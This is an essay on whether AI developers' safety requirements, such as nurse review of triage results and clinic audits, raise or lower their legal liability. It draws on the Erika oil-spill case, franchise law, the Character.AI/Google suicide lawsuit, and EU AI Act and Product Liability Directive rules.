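The appeals court in Washington counted Anthropic's control over its model against the company. A developer's lawyers may fear that control could also count against it in an ordinary damages claim. If a developer requires a nurse to check every triage result and audits clinics for compliance, an injured patient can argue that the developer took responsibility for safety and handled it badly. A developer that had imposed no requirements could reply that triage was the clinic's responsibility.

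Checks can therefore raise or lower what a developer expects to pay:

expected liability = chance of an accident × damages × chance that the developer has to pay.

Suppose a group of clinics has a 2% chance each year of a serious accident costing $50 million, and a 20% chance that a court would make the developer pay for it. The developer's expected liability is $200,000 a year. If its safety checks cut the chance of an accident to 0.5% but raise the chance of having to pay to 60%, its expected liability falls to $150,000. If the checks cut the chance of an accident only to 1.5%, its expected liability rises to $450,000. The developer would then save money by dropping checks that prevent an expected $250,000 of harm a year.

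### The sinking of the *Erika*

Oil companies have worried about this liability since Total vetted the tanker *Erika*. On 11 December 1999 the ship was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil across the Bay of Biscay in bad weather when its structure began to fail. It broke up and sank off Brittany the next day. About 19,800 tonnes escaped and fouled some 400 kilometres of coast, according to *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2013), a report by IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental body that compensates victims of oil spills.

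Total had used brokers to hire the *Erika* from a Bahamian company that handled the ship's commercial management. Total neither owned nor ran the ship, but it still owned the oil on board. Its subsidiaries had agreed to sell up to 280,000 tonnes of fuel oil to ENEL, an Italian electricity company, and the *Erika* was carrying the last delivery.

Investigators counted more than fifteen parties who might have had a hand in managing the ship, as Jaworski, in *La décision de la chambre criminelle de la Cour de cassation*, notes. The French courts convicted four:

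| Who | Role | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The man behind Tevere Shipping | Owner | Let the ship corrode through poor maintenance |
| The head of Panship | Technical manager | Ordered minimal repairs although he knew the ship's condition |
| RINA | Classification society | Renewed the class certificate after an inadequate inspection |
| Total | Customer | Accepted the ship after careless vetting |

(RINA is the same Italian group that later certified the clothing factory in Karachi.)

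No law required Total to vet the *Erika*, but its carelessness in doing so became a ground of liability in three steps. The first was to establish control. A French law of 1983 punished careless pollution by a ship's owner or operator, and by anyone else who had the power, in law or in fact, to control or direct the ship's management or movement. The trial court found that Total had exercised such a power in fact, according to the judgment of the Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The law therefore covered Total even though another company employed the crew.

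The second step was to find a fault, and the courts looked to Total's own rules. If Total had followed its internal procedures and time limits, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, a vetting inspection would have shown that the ship was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy periods and that its class certificate hadn't been renewed beyond two months. It would also have found anomalies suggesting worse problems. Total's lawyer rejected this after the 2010 appeal, saying the company couldn't possibly have known the ship was in a poor state, according to Reuters' *FRANCE*.

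This was enough for a criminal conviction, because French law required only ordinary carelessness. Making Total pay the victims required a further finding, because an international treaty on oil pollution protects charterers from such claims unless they intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. In 2010 the Paris appeal court held that Total had only been negligent and was therefore protected. On 25 September 2012 the Cour de cassation disagreed, found Total reckless, and made it liable for damages together with the other three.

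The fine was €375,000, but the damages were €203.8 million, including €4.3 million for harm to nature itself. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Erika* (2012) reports that Total had already paid most or all of the damages. The decision might easily have gone the other way, because the advocate general, who advises the court, had asked it to throw out the whole case on the grounds that the ship sank outside French territorial waters.

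Total might have had some protection if it had never vetted the ship, since it could more easily have denied controlling it. But the courts blamed Total for failing to follow its own vetting procedure. If its inspectors had followed the procedure and missed a hidden crack, the prosecution would have struggled to show carelessness, let alone recklessness.

US law has a comparable rule for people who take on a safety task they didn't have to perform. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, doing the task carelessly can make them liable to an injured outsider if their carelessness increased the risk, if they took over a duty that someone else owed to the outsider, or if somebody relied on them and harm resulted. A bad audit of a clinic wouldn't automatically make the developer liable to patients. But if the clinic stopped its own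 spot checks because the developer had promised to do them, a patient could argue that the clinic relied on the developer.

### Who was running the operation?

For most accidents at sea, the party that employs the crew is liable. If the master of a ship on a time charter carelessly hits another ship, the owner generally has to pay. Under a bareboat charter, the charterer takes the owner's place, because the owner has given up possession of the ship. The owner is then usually liable only for its own faults, such as a defect that existed at delivery.

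In *Guzman v. Pichirilo* (1962), the US Supreme Court held that an owner gets the protection of a bareboat charter only if it proves that it completely gave up possession, command and navigation of the ship. The owner can probably still send a surveyor to inspect the hull without risking that protection, since a surveyor doesn't command the ship. But if the owner kept the right to choose and direct the master, a court might find that there was never a bareboat charter.

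Oil spills are an exception. The treaty that protected charterers such as Total makes the registered owner liable without proof of fault, even if a bareboat charterer was running the ship. The owner therefore can't avoid this liability by taking less interest in the ship's safety. In return, the owner can usually limit what it pays. In the *Erika*'s case, the limit was about €12.8 million.

Franchising is closer to what AI developers do. A franchisor such as McDonald's lets an independent company run a restaurant under its name, as long as the company follows a detailed manual. If a customer is hurt, American courts generally ask whether the franchisor controlled, or had the right to control, the daily operation of the part of the business that caused the injury.

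In *Miller v. McDonald's* (1997), a woman in Oregon sued after biting into a stone in a Big Mac. The restaurant's franchise agreement set precise methods for handling food, and McDonald's sent people to check that the restaurant followed them. The appeals court sent the case to a jury because it thought jurors could reasonably find that McDonald's controlled the food handling that led to her injury.

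*Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen* (2004) reached the opposite result. An employee of an Arby's franchisee in Wisconsin, a prisoner on work release, walked out during his shift and shot two people in a nearby car park. The victims' side argued that the franchisee had hired and supervised him carelessly, and that Arby's was liable for this. Arby's also had a thick manual but didn't control the franchisee's hiring or supervision. The state's supreme court held that Arby's wasn't liable, because the usual quality standards in a franchise agreement don't amount to control over daily operations.

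A usage policy that requires a qualified person to review each result, but leaves the clinic to hire and schedule that person, looks more like Arby's manual. A policy that had the developer approve each nurse and set the number of minutes per patient would look more like McDonald's, at least when a rushed review caused the injury. The answer may differ within one product, because a developer that hosts the model and filters its answers has some control over what the model tells a patient, even if it has none over the nurse's working day.

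These cases concern vicarious liability, in which one party is held liable for another's fault. Staying out of daily operations wouldn't protect a developer whose own model was defective.

### Google and Character.AI

An American court considered that kind of claim in a case about Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after using the app for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google.

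Google didn't run Character Technologies' app. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Garcia alleged that the company's founders first developed the underlying technology as Google engineers. They left to start the company after Google refused to release their earlier model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied the start-up with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

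Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, as quoted in The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's factual claims were true, so she decided only whether they could make Google liable. She considered two theories.

The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, such a company is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product dangerous. Conway thought it wouldn't be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to Google's public technology. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the design,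 and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing. By contrast, in an earlier case, a company that had designed car seats jointly with the car maker hadn't taken a substantial part in integrating them.

The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. This requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so ignoring warning signs isn't enough. Conway inferred that Google might have had this knowledge, based on its internal research into the dangers of its own models. Aiding and abetting also requires substantial assistance, which excludes routine services that anyone can buy. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs.

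A developer that sells the same access to thousands of firms would have a good defense against the second theory, but a weaker one if its engineers had spent months helping one firm design a triage product.

The use of Google's research against it is troubling because lawyers might now advise companies not to write such reports. A company that had never studied its models would have had none for Garcia to cite. But having no reports would help only against the aiding and abetting claim. As the order notes, strict product liability doesn't require the manufacturer to know of the defect, so a component maker can be liable for a danger it never looked for.

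The judge dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether Google had done what Garcia alleged, and no appeals court reviewed the two theories.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a company whose software employers use to screen them. Judge Rita Lin held in 2024 that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from supplying an ordinary tool such as a spreadsheet. In May 2025 she let older applicants pursue their age claims collectively. The case suggests that a supplier's liability may depend on what its product decides as well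 as on what the supplier tells customers to do. But the 2024 ruling was preliminary, and no court seems to have held an AI developer liable after a trial for a product that another company built on its model.

### What does the AI Act require of each company?

The EU's AI Act assigns many of the duties in advance, so a developer has less to gain from staying ignorant. The "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The "deployer" uses it at work. In the triage example, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the product built on it, and the clinic is the deployer.

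The heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and for triaging emergency patients. They have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other things. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
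- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A clinic that bought a general office chatbot and used it to decide which emergency patients to see first could take on the provider's duties without writing any software, because it would have changed the chatbot's purpose. A company can also become the provider of a model by training it further, but only if the training passes a separate threshold based on computing power.

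When the clinic becomes the provider of the new system, the chatbot's original provider no longer has that role for it. The original provider must still cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A strict usage rule can therefore reduce a developer's duties. Banning medical triage puts a developer in a better position to use this exception than not mentioning triage, but a developer that allows triage if a nurse reviews the results probably can't rely on the exception.

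The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. None seem to have appeared, although there are model clauses for public bodies that buy AI.

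Article 53 applies to the model's developer whether or not the customer's product is high-risk. The developer must give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. The information must include the developer's acceptable use policies and the kinds of system the model is suitable for.

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the high-risk rules into questions that a provider can answer. They considered a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and shortlist them. The company that builds the system is responsible for its final compliance, even though the model's developer may keep much of the necessary evidence secret. The employer may then struggle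 to oversee the system, because its supplier doesn't fully understand it.

These duties start at different times. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers' information for companies that build on their models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
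| High-risk rules, including Article 25, for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

A triage product that also counts as a medical device may come under the last date. Until then, the software firm can ask for a written agreement on information and access, but the AI Act doesn't require the developer to sign one.

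### Control under the new Product Liability Directive

An injured patient can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data.

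A patient can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. If the triage product failed because the model was defective, the patient could claim from the software firm, the developer or both. A contract can't remove the patient's rights, but it can decide which company ultimately bears the cost, so the indemnities in developers' terms still have some value.

Under the directive's own definition, a manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification, or the addition or supply of a component. It also has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through somebody else.

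Control affects how long a manufacturer remains responsible. Normally, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update that was necessary for safety. If the developer's model classifies chest pain correctly in January and an update in March makes it less reliable, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the January version was safe.

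A developer that hosts its model can update it, and so has control under the definition. Dropping the nurse requirement or cancelling audits wouldn't change that, because the definition doesn't mention either. To lose control, the developer would have to hand over the weights and stop supplying updates. A customer's failure to install an update the developer offers is generally outside the developer's control.

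A restriction on modifications may even protect the developer. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. If the developer forbids a software firm from weakening the model's safeguards and the firm does it anyway, the developer can argue that it never authorised the change. That argument is much weaker if the developer approved the change without asking what it was for.

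The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds a model supplied this way into a product it sells is still liable for the product. If the product injures someone, the firm may have to pay all the compensation itself.

### Should developers ask for less?

A cautious lawyer could still advise a developer to impose as few requirements as possible. This advice makes the most sense for requirements that the developer can't or won't follow up on. If a developer promises to audit every clinic once a year but audits only one in forty, an injured patient's lawyer can easily compare what it promised with what it did. Detailed instructions about staffing also make the developer look more like the operator, without necessarily making patients safer.

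As general advice, though, it assumes that a developer avoids fault by not looking. Total said that it couldn't have known the *Erika*'s condition, but lost because it could have found out. A court might reason the same way about a developer that had received twenty complaints about a triage product and never asked whether a nurse was reviewing the results. Under American law, a supplier can also be negligent for giving a product to someone it has reason to know will use it dangerously.

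Legislators can impose the duty whether or not a company wants it. A 2017 French law requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, covering their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. These companies can't avoid the question of liability by having no plan, because having none breaks the law.

Governments can also encourage checks through safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that take specified precautions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programmes follow a recognised standard. A Texas AI law, in effect since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing or largely follows a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The Texas defence applies when the state's attorney general seeks penalties,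 so it wouldn't stop a patient from suing.

A safe harbour could remove the perverse incentive in the earlier example. If proper checks lowered the developer's chance of having to pay after an accident from 60% back to 20%, its expected liability would be $150,000 a year with checks that reduced the chance of an accident to 1.5%, and $200,000 without them. The checks would then save the developer money if they cost less than $50,000 a year. The patient might lose a defendant who could afford to pay, so the law would also have to ensure that the software firm or the clinic had enough insurance.

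A safe harbour would have to require the developer to carry out its safety plan as well as write one. If it required only a plan, it would have protected even the fentanyl manufacturers, who never enforced theirs. A developer that audited clinics as promised and acted on the results would be protected even if it missed something. It should lose the protection if an auditor reported that a nurse had approved eight of twenty plainly wrong results and it filed the report without acting on it.
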